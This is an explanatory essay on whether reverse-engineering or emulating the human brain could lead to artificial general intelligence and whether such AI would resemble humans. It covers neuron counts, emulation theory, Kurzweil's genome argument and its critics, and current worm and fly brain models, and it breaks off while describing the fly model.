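# Reverse-engineering the human brain as a route to artificial general intelligence, and whether AI would be built like one

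## What does it mean to reverse-engineer a brain?

Reverse-engineering a device means taking it apart to find out how it works, then building another that does the same job. People have long proposed doing this with the human brain as a way to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work a person can do. The brain is the only thing known to do all of that work, so researchers could study its methods, or copy it piece by piece, and run the result on a computer. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), an overview of the field's proposals, lists "human brain emulation" first and takes its version of the idea from the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*.

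People who expect reverse-engineering the brain to lead to artificial general intelligence often also assume that advanced AI would therefore have a brain's design, and might think and want things much as people do. Whether that follows depends on what "copying a brain" means, since the phrase can refer to several quite different projects.

### Neurons, synapses and how many there are

A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other cells and sends out a brief electrical pulse, or spike, when enough of them arrive close together. The spike travels to synapses, the junctions through which one neuron makes another more or less likely to fire. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that connect them. Plasticity is the set of rules by which synapses and neurons change with activity, and learning depends on it. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI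 transition*, an essay written with help from an AI model, distinguishes changes that last up to a few seconds, changes in synaptic strength over minutes to hours, and the growth and loss of whole synapses over days to weeks. Because synapses grow and disappear, a connectome records the wiring only at a particular time. According to the essay, a computer model with the right wiring but no plasticity might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form a new memory.

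The usual estimate for the human brain is 86 billion neurons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides these into about 69 billion in the cerebellum, a small structure at the back of the head, about 16 billion in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet, and less than a billion everywhere else. The total is less certain than it looks, because it comes from a 2009 study of four brains, all male. In *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024), the Oxford mathematician Alain Goriely calculated that such a small sample gives a 95% confidence interval of 73 to 99 billion for the average. The one other count he found, of five elderly women, gives an interval of about 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has a good explanation for the gap. Roberto Lent, whose group made that second count, nevertheless defends the 86 billion figure against complaints about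 sample size and method in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025).

The number of synapses is less certain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives 170 trillion, AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* gives 180 to 320 trillion, and Zanichelli and colleagues report estimates from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They consider one estimate more precise than the rest, 164 trillion give or take 17%, but it covers only the neocortex, which is nearly all of the cerebral cortex. If that estimate is right, a total of 170 trillion for the whole brain is probably too low, because it leaves very few synapses for the other 70 billion neurons. For most purposes here, it is enough to know that the brain has roughly a hundred billion neurons with a few thousand connections each.

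### Three levels at which to copy

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in his 1982 book *Vision* that explaining an information-processing system requires answering three questions: what it computes and why, what algorithm it uses (its representations and steps), and what hardware it runs on.

At Marr's first level, recognising a face is the task of identifying a person from an image, and the answer should stay the same when the light, the angle, or the person's age or haircut changes. An engineer who copies the brain at this level copies only the task and can use a different method. Some phones, for example, unlock by projecting thousands of infrared dots onto the owner's face and measuring its shape in depth, which no human does.

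At the second level, the engineer wants to know what procedure people use. Psychologists have found that turning a picture upside down hurts our recognition of faces far more than our recognition of houses, which suggests that we recognize a face as a whole rather than feature by feature. A program that copied this procedure would run on ordinary chips and contain nothing resembling a cell, but it should have the same trouble with upside-down faces as we do. This kind of copying doesn't require much neuroscience. Since the 1970s psychologists have written programs known as cognitive architectures, which specify the parts of a mind that stay fixed while it acquires knowledge and skills (its memory systems, learning mechanisms and means of control). ACT-R, one of the best known, grew largely out of experiments on memory and problem-solving.

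The third level is the cells. Here the engineer records every neuron and synapse in the patch of someone's cortex that responds to faces, and the rules by which each part affects its neighbours, then reproduces all of this in software. She doesn't need to know that the patch has anything to do with faces. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), which framed most later work, hypothesizes that the same is true of the brain in general. Copying it would require a database of low-level facts and the local rules that determine how the brain changes from one moment to the next, and someone could have all of this without understanding how the parts produce intelligence.

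So "reverse-engineering" can mean either finding the principle by which the brain works and discarding the details, or capturing the details in the hope that understanding the principle won't be necessary.

The second project still requires some understanding, because somebody has to decide which details to collect. The hardware level can itself be described in more or less detail. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a digital neuron as a formula for how a neuron behaves given its inputs. The formula may capture only whether the cell is on or off, or it may model the cell's membrane and its ion channels, the tiny pores through which charge flows. Even a simple digital neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of adjustable numbers, and a detailed one can have millions. Zanichelli and colleagues report that experts disagree about whether a copy must include hormones, the brain's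 many non-neuronal cells, or individual molecules, and they treat the question as one for experiment. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that understanding function could help researchers collect only the details they need. That seems right, and it means their distinction between copying and understanding is likely to be much less clear in the laboratory than in theory.

### Three kinds of system

Three kinds of system correspond, roughly, to these choices.

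A whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. Its builders copy the hardware level, or as much of it as they think matters. Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the original brain's neurons.

Brain-like AI uses principles taken from the brain without copying any individual's brain. For example, an engineer might borrow the way the cortex learns and leave out everything else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others call this neuromorphic AI. The name can be confusing because hardware engineers use "neuromorphic" for chips with neuron-like circuits, which brain-like AI doesn't need.

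De novo AI is AI that people design or train without copying the brain's overall organisation, though it may still use ideas from neuroscience. Today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are the main example. Schons compares them to aeroplanes, which fly without reproducing a bird's feathers and muscles. The border with brain-like AI is blurred, because language models are artificial neural networks, whose simple units descend from early, simplified mathematical models of neurons.

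### Emulation and simulation

A language model can finish a sentence much as a person would. Why doesn't that make it even a rough copy of a person?

To explain what reverse-engineering a brain means, brain-emulation researchers use a distinction from computer science that Sandberg and Bostrom applied to brains. A simulation matches a system's outputs, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs. In their notation, a brain has a state x(t) at each moment. A rule f takes that state and the inputs I to the next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a second rule g turns the state into output, O(t) = g(x(t)). A model has its own state and two rules, F and G. It simulates the brain if it starts in nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one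 relabelling of the states, so the match doesn't depend on a convenient choice of G.

The strict version is too demanding, as they point out. Even a network of three neurons can be chaotic, so two copies that start in very slightly different states drift apart. But real brains keep working despite noise, so a reasonable standard is that the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise. The copy would then do something the original might have done, rather than exactly what it did.

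Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on one person's diary. Such a model could learn the writer's style and opinions and produce new entries that would fool her friends. But if asked about something from her childhood that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely make up a plausible story. An emulation of her brain would find the memory or report that there wasn't one. A diary contains far less information than the brain that wrote it, so many different brains could have produced the same pages, and a model trained only on those pages could not determine which one did.

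An emulation is not necessarily a better model than a simulation. Zanichelli and colleagues treat whether a model is an emulation and how faithful it is as separate questions, and a crude emulation could easily predict someone's behaviour worse than a good simulation does. AGI also does not require emulation, because it is defined by the work a system can do. A client who wants a contract drafted does not need the drafter's internal states to map one-to-one onto anybody's neurons.

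A working model of a generic human brain would be enough for AGI, provided it could learn. Sandberg and Bostrom reserve the term "person emulation" for a model of one specific mind, which is what people who hope to survive death as software would need.

### The route claim and the copying assumption

The **route claim** is that reverse-engineering or copying the brain is a workable way to reach AGI or, in a stronger form, the most likely way. The **copying assumption** is that advanced AI would be built like a human brain and would therefore resemble it in mechanism, thought or motives.

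Even in its strong form, the claim that reverse-engineering the brain is a route to AGI doesn't imply that AGI would be built like a brain. That conclusion requires the brain to be the only route.

The weak route claim could be true even if the copying assumption is false. Suppose a laboratory scans a brain, runs it, and has a system that can do a lawyer's or a chemist's job, which makes the weak route claim true. A few years later, a rival trains a system of some other design that does the same jobs at a hundredth of the cost. The emulations might even have helped by doing the design work. If most of the world's advanced AI is soon of this second kind, you could learn little about it from a description of the human brain, and the copying assumption would be false.

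A system can also resemble a brain without being copied from one. Octopuses and humans both have eyes with a lens that focuses an image onto a sheet of light-sensitive cells, although their last common ancestor had no such eye. Similar problems sometimes have similar solutions, and if that is true of intelligence, engineers who never looked at a brain might still build something that works like one. Language models could also pick up human habits of thought more directly, because they learn from text that people wrote. In such a case, the copying assumption would be false, because nobody modeled the system on a brain, but its conclusion that the system resembles us would still be true.

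The claims are separate and need different evidence. How well researchers can model the nervous system of a worm or a fly helps show whether reverse-engineering the brain is a plausible route to artificial general intelligence, but it has almost no bearing on whether a language model resembles a person. Comparing the inner workings of language models with recordings from human brains helps answer that second question, but it would not help researchers scan a brain.

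### Human-like in what sense?

An AI system could resemble a human in different ways. It could have a similar mechanism, with the same kinds of internal process producing its behaviour. It could have similar patterns of thought and error, being quick at the things people do quickly and fooled by the same illusions. Or it could have similar motives and want what people want, such as company, status, fairness or revenge.

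People conflate these because they occur together in humans, but they can occur separately in machines. The imagined program that has trouble recognizing upside-down faces shares our pattern of error, and possibly our algorithm, but has no motives. The diary model would sound like the diary's author without having her brain's mechanism. Even humans, who share a mechanism, can have different aims. A hospice nurse and a con man have brains built on the same general plan, and no neuroanatomist could tell from that plan which of them to trust.

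People concerned about AI most often want to draw conclusions about motives from mechanism. Zanichelli and colleagues list among the reasons for pursuing brain emulation some researchers' hope that AI with an architecture like ours would be easier to align with human values. Schons came to the subject with much the same hope but writes that he is now less certain of it because AI is developing so quickly. His worry is more about timing than about the inference itself.

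The inference has its own weakness, even in the most favourable case, an emulation of one particular person. Her wiring might be copied perfectly while the rules of plasticity were slightly off. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that those rules are sensitive to small chemical changes, citing common antidepressants, which alter emotional processing, and the effects of lost sleep on memory. An emulation with such an error would probably still be coherent, but according to the essay it would likely drift from the original over time, much as a person can under long-term use of a drug, and end up recognisably similar but with a changed personality.

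## Why would copying the brain be a route to general intelligence?

The simplest argument that copying the brain could lead to AGI is that human brains already have general intelligence. Brains are physical objects, so at least one arrangement of matter can have it. People trying to build AGI have seen a working example, unlike people trying to build perpetual motion machines.

A brain isn't a computer chip, so the argument also needs a reason to think a computer could do what a brain does. Sandberg and Bostrom draw on the physical Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine (an idealised computer with unlimited memory) can compute anything that a physical process can compute. If thinking is something the brain computes, a computer could in principle do it too. The physicist Roger Penrose disagrees because he believes the brain relies on physics that no computer can reproduce,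 but few neuroscientists have accepted this view. Sandberg and Bostrom also warn that even if the thesis is true, the computation might be too large for any machine we could build.

### What birds proved about aircraft

The human brain shows that one design for general intelligence works, but other designs may be better or easier for an engineer to build.

Birds showed that something heavier than air could fly, and for centuries people built machines with flapping wings, which mostly failed. A bird's wing provides both lift and thrust by flapping. Around 1800 the English engineer George Cayley proposed using a fixed wing for lift and a separate device for thrust. The Wright brothers kept this separation. They got an idea for controlling roll from the way birds twist their wingtips, but they worked out their wing shapes by measuring lift in a wind tunnel.

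The neuroscientist Sejnowski (2010) argues in *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* that understanding brains should lead to machines with cognitive abilities, just as physicists' understanding of nature let engineers build aeroplanes and radios. His example is a car that drives better than we do because it shares information about road conditions with other cars. Human brains can't do that, so even on his view a machine based on brain research need not be much like a brain.

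The comparison with flight has its limits. Aircraft are better than birds at carrying people long distances quickly, but they can't land on a twig, heal a torn wing or find their own food. If general intelligence is a long list of abilities and not one measurable quantity like payload, engineers may have to copy more of the brain than aircraft designers copied of the bird. The Wrights could also measure lift directly, while nobody has an equivalent measurement for intelligence. This makes it hard to tell which features of the brain are essential, like the shape of a wing, and which can be left out, like feathers.

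Flight also evolved at least four times, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, with very different wings, so anyone who compared a bat with a beetle had evidence that several designs would work. Human-level intelligence has evolved only once, so we can't learn from biology whether the brain's design is one of many or close to the only one. The existence proof supports the weak route claim, that copying a brain could work, but not the strong one.

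### Copying without a theory of thought

There is one thing the Wrights could not do with a bird, which was to scan it and run the scan. Someone who could do that with a brain might not need to know which features matter for intelligence. The argument goes like this:

1. A model that reproduces a brain's parts accurately enough, and the way each part affects its neighbours, will do what the brain does.
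2. Researchers can measure the parts and their local effects without knowing how they produce thought.
3. So people could build a general intelligence without a theory of intelligence.

Sandberg and Bostrom argued for copying the brain because emulation depends on better technology and requires no theoretical breakthrough about how thought works. Bostrom repeated this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He and Sandberg also saw a practical advantage in having a well-defined goal, because they thought nobody in 2008 had a clear measure of how far ordinary AI research was from success.

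The difficulty is deciding what counts as "accurately enough". Sandberg and Bostrom call the choice of which properties to reproduce a crucial issue, and illustrate it with software that lets a new computer run programs written for an old one. The software usually reproduces the bits in the old machine's memory and the way its processor changes them, and ignores the electronics. But if the old machine produced some analogue video effect, the software might have to model the circuits in detail. A programmer can find out how much detail is needed because engineers designed the old machine and wrote manuals for it, but nobody has a manual for the brain.

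The economist Robin Hanson argues that the brain evolved to process signals reliably, so it must be insensitive to most of its own physical details. People can still do most jobs after a knock on the head or a moderate dose of a drug that interferes with the chemicals neurons use to signal. Artificial ears leave out nearly everything about the biological ear and still let people hear.

This suggests that most details are irrelevant. But it also weakens the second premise, because the engineers who built artificial ears knew that an ear turns the frequencies in a sound into signals on a nerve, and they could ignore anything that didn't contribute to that. Suppose researchers emulate a mouse's brain and the virtual mouse doesn't move. They may have mismeasured one class of synapse, left out a hormone or lost some fibres in the scan. If they don't know what the circuits do, they would mostly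 have to find the fault by trial and error. A theory of thought may be unnecessary in principle, but some theory of what the parts do would probably save decades.

### Kurzweil's argument from the genome

Ray Kurzweil told an audience in August 2010 that the aim is to find the brain's principle of operation, not necessarily to build a grand simulation. He therefore has to show that the principle is simple enough to find, which he tries to do by measuring the size of the genome.

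Ganapati reports Kurzweil's estimate of the size of the brain's design in *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020*. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, which takes two bits to record, so the total is 6 billion bits, or 750 million bytes (Kurzweil rounds this up to 800 million). Much of the genome is repetitive, and he believes lossless compression would reduce it to about 50 million bytes. He assigns half of that to the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes, or a million lines of code at 25 bytes a line. If the genome contains the brain's design, that design is no bigger than the large commercial programs people already write.

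The compressed figure is the least reliable of these numbers. Kurzweil gives it as 23 million bytes in Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT* and as 30 to 100 million in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*. Programs designed to compress DNA typically shrink a human genome by only about a fifth, because the copies of a repeated sequence have mutated and no longer match. To get near 50 million bytes, you have to discard the DNA that appears to do nothing, which is a judgement about biology rather than lossless compression.

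But the argument doesn't depend much on this step, because even the uncompressed genome is tiny compared with the brain's wiring. It takes about 37 bits to pick out one neuron among 86 billion, so a list of where each of 170 trillion synapses leads would take nearly 800 trillion bytes, about a million times the size of the genome. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) also concludes that a worm's genome could specify its few thousand connections one by one, but ours can only contain rules for growing them.

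In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, the biologist PZ Myers rejects the whole approach because the design of the brain is not in the genome. The genome contains molecular tools and some conditional logic for using them, and the brain develops through billions of interactions between cells in the embryo. He gives the example of RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that Kurzweil's method would reduce to about 12 bytes. Biologists learned what RHEB does by altering it and seeing what happened to other proteins, and they could not have worked this out from its sequence.

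According to *The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024), a genome doesn't have a part for each part of the organism, as a blueprint does for a building. The paper compares the genome to the short code inside an autoencoder, a neural network that squeezes pictures of, say, horses through a narrow middle layer and learns to expand the result into new pictures of horses. The code is useless without the decoder, the half of the network that expands it. For a genome, the decoder is the cells of the embryo, which the embryo has to build and rebuild as it grows.

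Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed working out the brain from the genome, and had argued only that the genome limits how complex the brain's design can be. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, replied that a small seed doesn't limit the complexity of what grows from it. He compared Kurzweil's argument to counting the transistors in an Intel processor and claiming to know from that how little information is needed to create Microsoft Word.

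Kurzweil is closer to being right on this narrow point, because the design of a newborn's brain probably does have a short description, given living cells to read it. Microsoft Word doesn't grow out of a processor, because programmers supply it. For a brain, the outside information comes from the machinery of the egg, chance events during development, and experience. Assuming living cells accounts for the egg's machinery. Chance probably doesn't matter much for whether a person is intelligent, since identical twins have differently wired brains and both learn to talk. Experience matters enormously, but Kurzweil allows for it, saying that even a perfect simulation would do nothing until someone trained it.

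Experiments also provide some support for the idea that a short code can encode a lot of ability. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, compressed the connections of ordinary artificial networks by several orders of magnitude, then rebuilt the networks from the compressed version. Without further training, some of the rebuilt networks performed nearly as well as fully trained ones.

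A software engineer can't rely on living cells to turn the genome into a brain. She can simulate the chemistry of a developing embryo, which is the enormous job Myers describes, or look for a different short description that suits a computer. Kurzweil gives no reason to think that this search would be quick. There are 2 to the power of 200 million possible programs of 25 million bytes, so knowing the length of the right one barely helps in finding it.

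### The complexity brake

Kurzweil expects the problem of finding it to be solved because science keeps speeding up. He predicts about 20,000 years of progress in the 21st century, measured at the rate of the year 2000. In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that brain science instead slows down, because the brain gets harder to understand as researchers learn more about it. They called this the complexity brake. Researchers find more variation between neurons as they look more closely, according to a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011).

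AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* argues that the software for human-level AI has to come from understanding the brain in detail, duplicating brains, or creating something equivalent from scratch. On this argument, the complexity brake makes a detailed understanding unlikely by 2045, the date of Kurzweil's forecast. As for duplicating brains, Allen and Greaves, in the article discussed in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, point out that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because you would also need to know how the parts work together.

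In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) again argued from the size of the genome, this time in reply to Allen. If evolution had shaped every circuit in the brain separately, the design would need far more information than the genome can hold, so most of the brain must consist of repeated patterns. He had already told Myers that the cerebellum repeats one module of four types of neuron about ten billion times, and that the cortex repeats a more complicated one about a billion times. Two years later he put the number of cortical modules at 300 million, which suggests that these figures are estimates rather than counts. Myers accepts that the cortex is repetitive but says that each of its main neurons is also "as unique as a snowflake", and that the differences matter.

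The size of the genome limits how many separate designs neuroscientists have to discover, but we can't use it to predict how fast they will discover them. Myers criticises Kurzweil for offering no measure of how much we know about the brain or how much we still need to know. That criticism applies to Allen and Greaves too, because a slowdown in progress is as hard to measure as an acceleration.

Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, gave a different reply, pointing out that people can scan and simulate things they don't understand. But they would still have the problem of knowing which details to scan.

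### Finding the learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts something like the complexity brake but thinks it hardly matters. In a 2020 essay, he argued that building brain-inspired AGI is "infinitely easier" than understanding the brain.

Byrnes's best example is a cluster of about thirty neurons that drives the rhythm of a crab's or lobster's stomach. Its mechanism is still very complicated after decades of study, but its function is just to produce a regular oscillation, which a programmer can write in a single line of code. His first premise generalises from this example. If a circuit does something useful, people can work out what that is and write ordinary code to do it, however strange the biological version may be.

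His second premise is that human intelligence comes mostly from one learning algorithm. He believes the neocortex is roughly uniform and does much the same thing everywhere. It finds patterns in its inputs, builds a model that predicts what will happen, and uses the model to choose actions that bring rewards. An engineer who wants AGI needs this algorithm, but not what a particular adult has learned or most of the instincts in older structures such as the brainstem.

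Byrnes expects human intelligence to be easier to understand than the nervous system of a worm with a hundred neurons. With human intelligence, we know which abilities we want to explain, such as holding a conversation or inventing a tool. To understand everything about the worm, though, we would have to decide whether each tiny chemical quirk is an accident or helps the worm survive some situation that comes up once in twelve generations. He agrees that explaining one particular behaviour of the worm would be much easier than explaining human intelligence.

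The second premise is more doubtful. Byrnes admits that the cortex depends on signals from elsewhere in the brain, for example to mark human speech as worth attending to. If learning relies heavily on such signals, the algorithm alone won't be enough. Zador stresses how much animals can do before they learn anything. Colts walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. He wrote in 2019 that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning. Language models have since shown otherwise, which suggests that general-purpose learning can go further than he expected, although these models learn from vastly more words than any child hears.

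Byrnes is confident that neuroscientists already vaguely understand the algorithm, but he calls this a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling". Even if the algorithm is simple, neuroscientists still have to find it in the data, and a well-known experiment tested whether their methods could do so.

### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the methods of neuroscience on a processor people already understand, the MOS 6502. It was used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a near-identical version ran the Atari games console. Hobbyists had removed the casing from several of these chips, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how the processor's 3,510 switching transistors connect. This produced a complete connectome of the chip, accurate enough for a simulated copy to run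 old video games.

Jonas and Kording used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". The simulation was far too slow for anyone to play the games, so the researchers recorded about ten seconds of each one starting up. They could see every transistor and wire at every moment, which no neuroscientist can do with a mammal's brain.

Any student of computer engineering can explain what the chip does. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, uses an arithmetic unit to change the numbers in a few small stores called registers, and repeats. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether their methods would recover any of this.

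They first used an algorithm they had developed for connectomes to sort the transistors in one region into several types by their connections. Some of the types matched real roles, such as holding a value until the next tick of the clock, but physically the chip has only one type of transistor. Then they disabled the transistors one at a time, much as a neuroscientist might study patients with brain damage, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while losing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two of the games and 186 for only one. Those 186 do small general jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, that one game happened to need during those few seconds, but a careless researcher might conclude that some of them are specific to Donkey Kong.

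They then analysed the chip's activity in five ways that are standard for brain recordings.

| Analysis | What it found | What the chip was doing |
|---|---|---|
| How each transistor's switching rate varies with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors strongly "prefer" certain brightnesses | The five examples they show have no direct role in setting brightness |
| Correlations among 64 transistors | Pairs look almost independent, but the group is strongly coordinated | Very simple interactions produce the same pattern that people find in brains |
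| Average activity in each region, similar to brain waves | Each region has its own rhythms | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | Registers influence the accumulator, where results collect, but in Pitfall the accumulator doesn't influence the registers | The influence runs both ways |
| Reducing the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns | Some patterns match the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip handles instructions |

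Many of these results looked like published findings about brains, and some were true, but none explained the processor's instructions, registers and adders. More data would not have helped, since the simulation already produced about 1.5 gigabytes a second.

How much this tells us about the brain depends on how similar the chip is to a brain. Jonas and Kording acknowledge many differences. The chip is deterministic, a small team designed it in a few years, and a typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor. Most of these differences should make the chip easier to understand. But Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that we don't know whether the brain has a hierarchy of modules like a chip's. If it doesn't, the methods' failure to find the chip's hierarchy is weaker evidence about what they miss in brains.

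A processor also differs from a brain in being a general-purpose machine. The game is in the software, so it would be surprising to find a part of the chip devoted to Donkey Kong. Much of what a brain can do is in its wiring rather than in separate software, and parts of it are specialised. People who lose a particular patch of cortex, for example, permanently lose much of their ability to recognise faces. Damage can therefore reveal more about a brain than about a 6502, although, as Jonas and Kording would say, knowing where something happens is only a first step towards knowing how it happens.

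The experiment is encouraging for people who want to copy a brain without understanding it. A simulation built from the hobbyists' wiring diagram ran Donkey Kong, and nobody had to find the adders in the recordings to make it work. But the hobbyists knew exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs, and neuroscientists don't know this for most neurons.

It is less encouraging for Kurzweil and Byrnes, who need somebody to extract the principle. Jonas and Kording blame the methods rather than concluding that this is impossible. They say they would have done better if they had known that processors contain adders, because they could then have looked for one. Byrnes recommends much the same approach, and hopes that researchers will come to the brain already knowing what useful algorithms look like. This may well be the best way to study the brain, but it makes the brain less important as a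 route to AGI. If engineers have to invent a learning algorithm before they can recognise it in the cortex, they can run it on a computer and see how intelligent it is.

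## How close is anyone to emulating a whole brain?

Researchers have had the wiring of one small worm for about forty years and the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain since 2024, but no one has yet faithfully emulated either animal, let alone a mouse or a person. The hobbyists who copied the 6502 chip had its complete wiring diagram and also knew exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs, but nobody has both kinds of information for a brain.

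Emulating a brain takes three steps. Researchers record the activity of a living brain, map its wiring after the animal has died, and build a model and test it against the recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on this.

### Recording, mapping and modelling

Researchers record spikes directly by pushing thin probes into the brain. Modern probes can record several thousand neurons at once, to the millisecond, but only neurons close to the probe. Calcium imaging covers far more neurons. Researchers alter an animal's genes so that its neurons glow when calcium flows into them, as it does when they fire, and then film the glow through a microscope. They have filmed about a million neurons at once in a mouse's cortex, which is only about 1% of its brain. The glow also fades slowly, and the films often capture only 1 to 30 frames a second,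 so separate spikes blur together.

Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers have come closest with the larval zebrafish, recording about 80% of its brain, and the worm, recording about half of its neurons. Most recordings last minutes or hours, usually with the animal's head fixed in place. Zanichelli's team expects that recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future, because of physical limits that better engineering may not remove.

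Mapping has gone better, partly because it can be done on a dead brain, which doesn't move. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. In 2018, one fly neuron took about 11 hours of human work. FlyWire, the Princeton-led project that mapped a female fly's brain, reduced this to 19 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the full cost of mapping a neuron was about $16,500 for the original worm diagram, in 2025 dollars, and about $100 in recent zebrafish work.

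The only complete brain maps so far are of worms and flies. The largest densely mapped piece of a mouse's brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the whole. Researchers have also imaged a cubic millimetre of human cortex, roughly a millionth of a brain, but they have fully checked only 104 of the sample's 16,000 or so neurons.

An electron microscope shows a neuron's shape but very little of its chemistry, such as which receptors sit at a synapse. A newer method, expansion microscopy, may help. Technicians soak the tissue in a polymer that swells it up to twenty times in each direction. An ordinary light microscope can then make out synapses, and fluorescent labels can mark particular proteins.

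For the third step, modellers write a formula for each neuron, connect the neurons according to the map, and set the remaining numbers so that the model's activity matches the recordings. Computing speed is no longer the main difficulty. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that a single recent graphics chip could do the arithmetic for a mouse-brain model with simple neurons in real time, although the model would need one to two terabytes of memory and the chip has 288 gigabytes.

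Modellers mostly lack data. Mapping larger brains is becoming feasible, but recording all their activity is not, so anyone who models a mouse or human brain will have to infer how most neurons behave from their shape, connections and molecules. Nobody knows how to do this reliably. Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to first learn how structure determines activity in small animals, by recording and mapping the same individual's brain. One group has recorded about 70,000 neurons in a single larval zebrafish for two hours while it responded to moving patterns, flashes and other stimuli. In September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues expected that fish's wiring diagram in about a year.

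### The worm

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long, and the adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons. Researchers published its wiring diagram in 1986, after fifteen years of tracing neurons with coloured pens on printed micrographs. The diagram included about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 direct electrical connections between neurons and 2,000 connections to muscles. Other groups have since mapped about ten more worms.

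The diagram shows which neurons touch, but not what happens when one of them becomes active. In many of the worm's neurons, voltage rises and falls smoothly instead of spiking. Researchers have measured the electrical properties of only a few of these neurons, because doing so means cutting open an immobilised worm and recording from one or two cells at a time.

Much of the signalling also bypasses the wiring. The worm makes over 300 neuropeptides, small proteins that drift away from the neuron that released them and act on any cell with the right receptor. In 2023 Randi and colleagues switched on the worm's head neurons with light and measured the effect on other neurons across 23,433 pairs. The signals often did not follow the routes expected from the wiring, and the researchers attributed this to signalling outside the synapses.

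Two worms of the same age and sex can also differ in as many as 40 to 50% of their synaptic connections. Both still crawl, feed and find mates, so either many of these connections don't matter or the worms compensate for the differences in ways nobody has mapped.

OpenWorm's volunteers have been trying to build a virtual worm since 2011. Their model combines simulated neurons with a simulated body in fluid, and it can crawl. Measurements of the worm's ion channels are scarce, so the team borrowed many values from other species. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals go only from the neurons to the body, so the virtual worm can't feel what it bumps into.

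BAAIWorm, which a Chinese team published in 2024, closes this loop. It has 136 detailed neurons and a body with 96 muscles, and the simulated worm zigzags towards food as real worms do. The team checked five of the neuron models against recordings from real cells and used similar values for the rest. A computer adjusted the strengths of the synapses, which the team hadn't measured, until the network's activity resembled recordings of a living worm. With fewer than half of the worm's neurons and a single behaviour, BAAIWorm is well short of the 90% that Zanichelli and colleagues require of a whole-brain model. It also can't learn, whereas real worms can learn to avoid the smell of food that has made them ill.

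Researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram for forty years without producing a working emulation, but for most of that time they couldn't have collected the other data they needed. They first controlled worm neurons with light in 2005, and until quite recently it was difficult to follow individual neurons in a body that bends and stretches. In 2023 a group of researchers proposed to measure how every neuron responds to its inputs by activating neurons systematically over thousands of hours of experiments, but they have announced no budget. The worm is good evidence that a wiring diagram alone isn't enough, but much weaker evidence that emulation would still fail once somebody had made the other measurements.

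The worm may also be a misleading case, because most larger animals rely more on spikes. A fly has over 400 times as many neurons as the worm, but a very simple model of how its neurons fire has worked better than expected.

### What the fly model predicts

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the FlyWire map into a running model of 127,400 neurons. Each neuron has a voltage that drifts back to its resting value when nothing happens. When a neuron fires, it changes the voltage of each neuron it connects to by an amount proportional to

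n × s × W

where n is the number of synapses between the two, s is +1 if the first neuron excites others and −1 if it inhibits them, and W is the effect of one synapse. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the receiving neuron fires too and its voltage resets.

The map supplies n, the number of synapses between two neurons. The sign, which marks a connection as excitatory or inhibitory, comes from software that predicts each neuron's chemical messenger from electron microscope images. Shiu and colleagues took the neurons' electrical properties from earlier studies of flies, so W, the strength of a single synapse, was the only number they had to choose. They did not train the network to behave like a fly.

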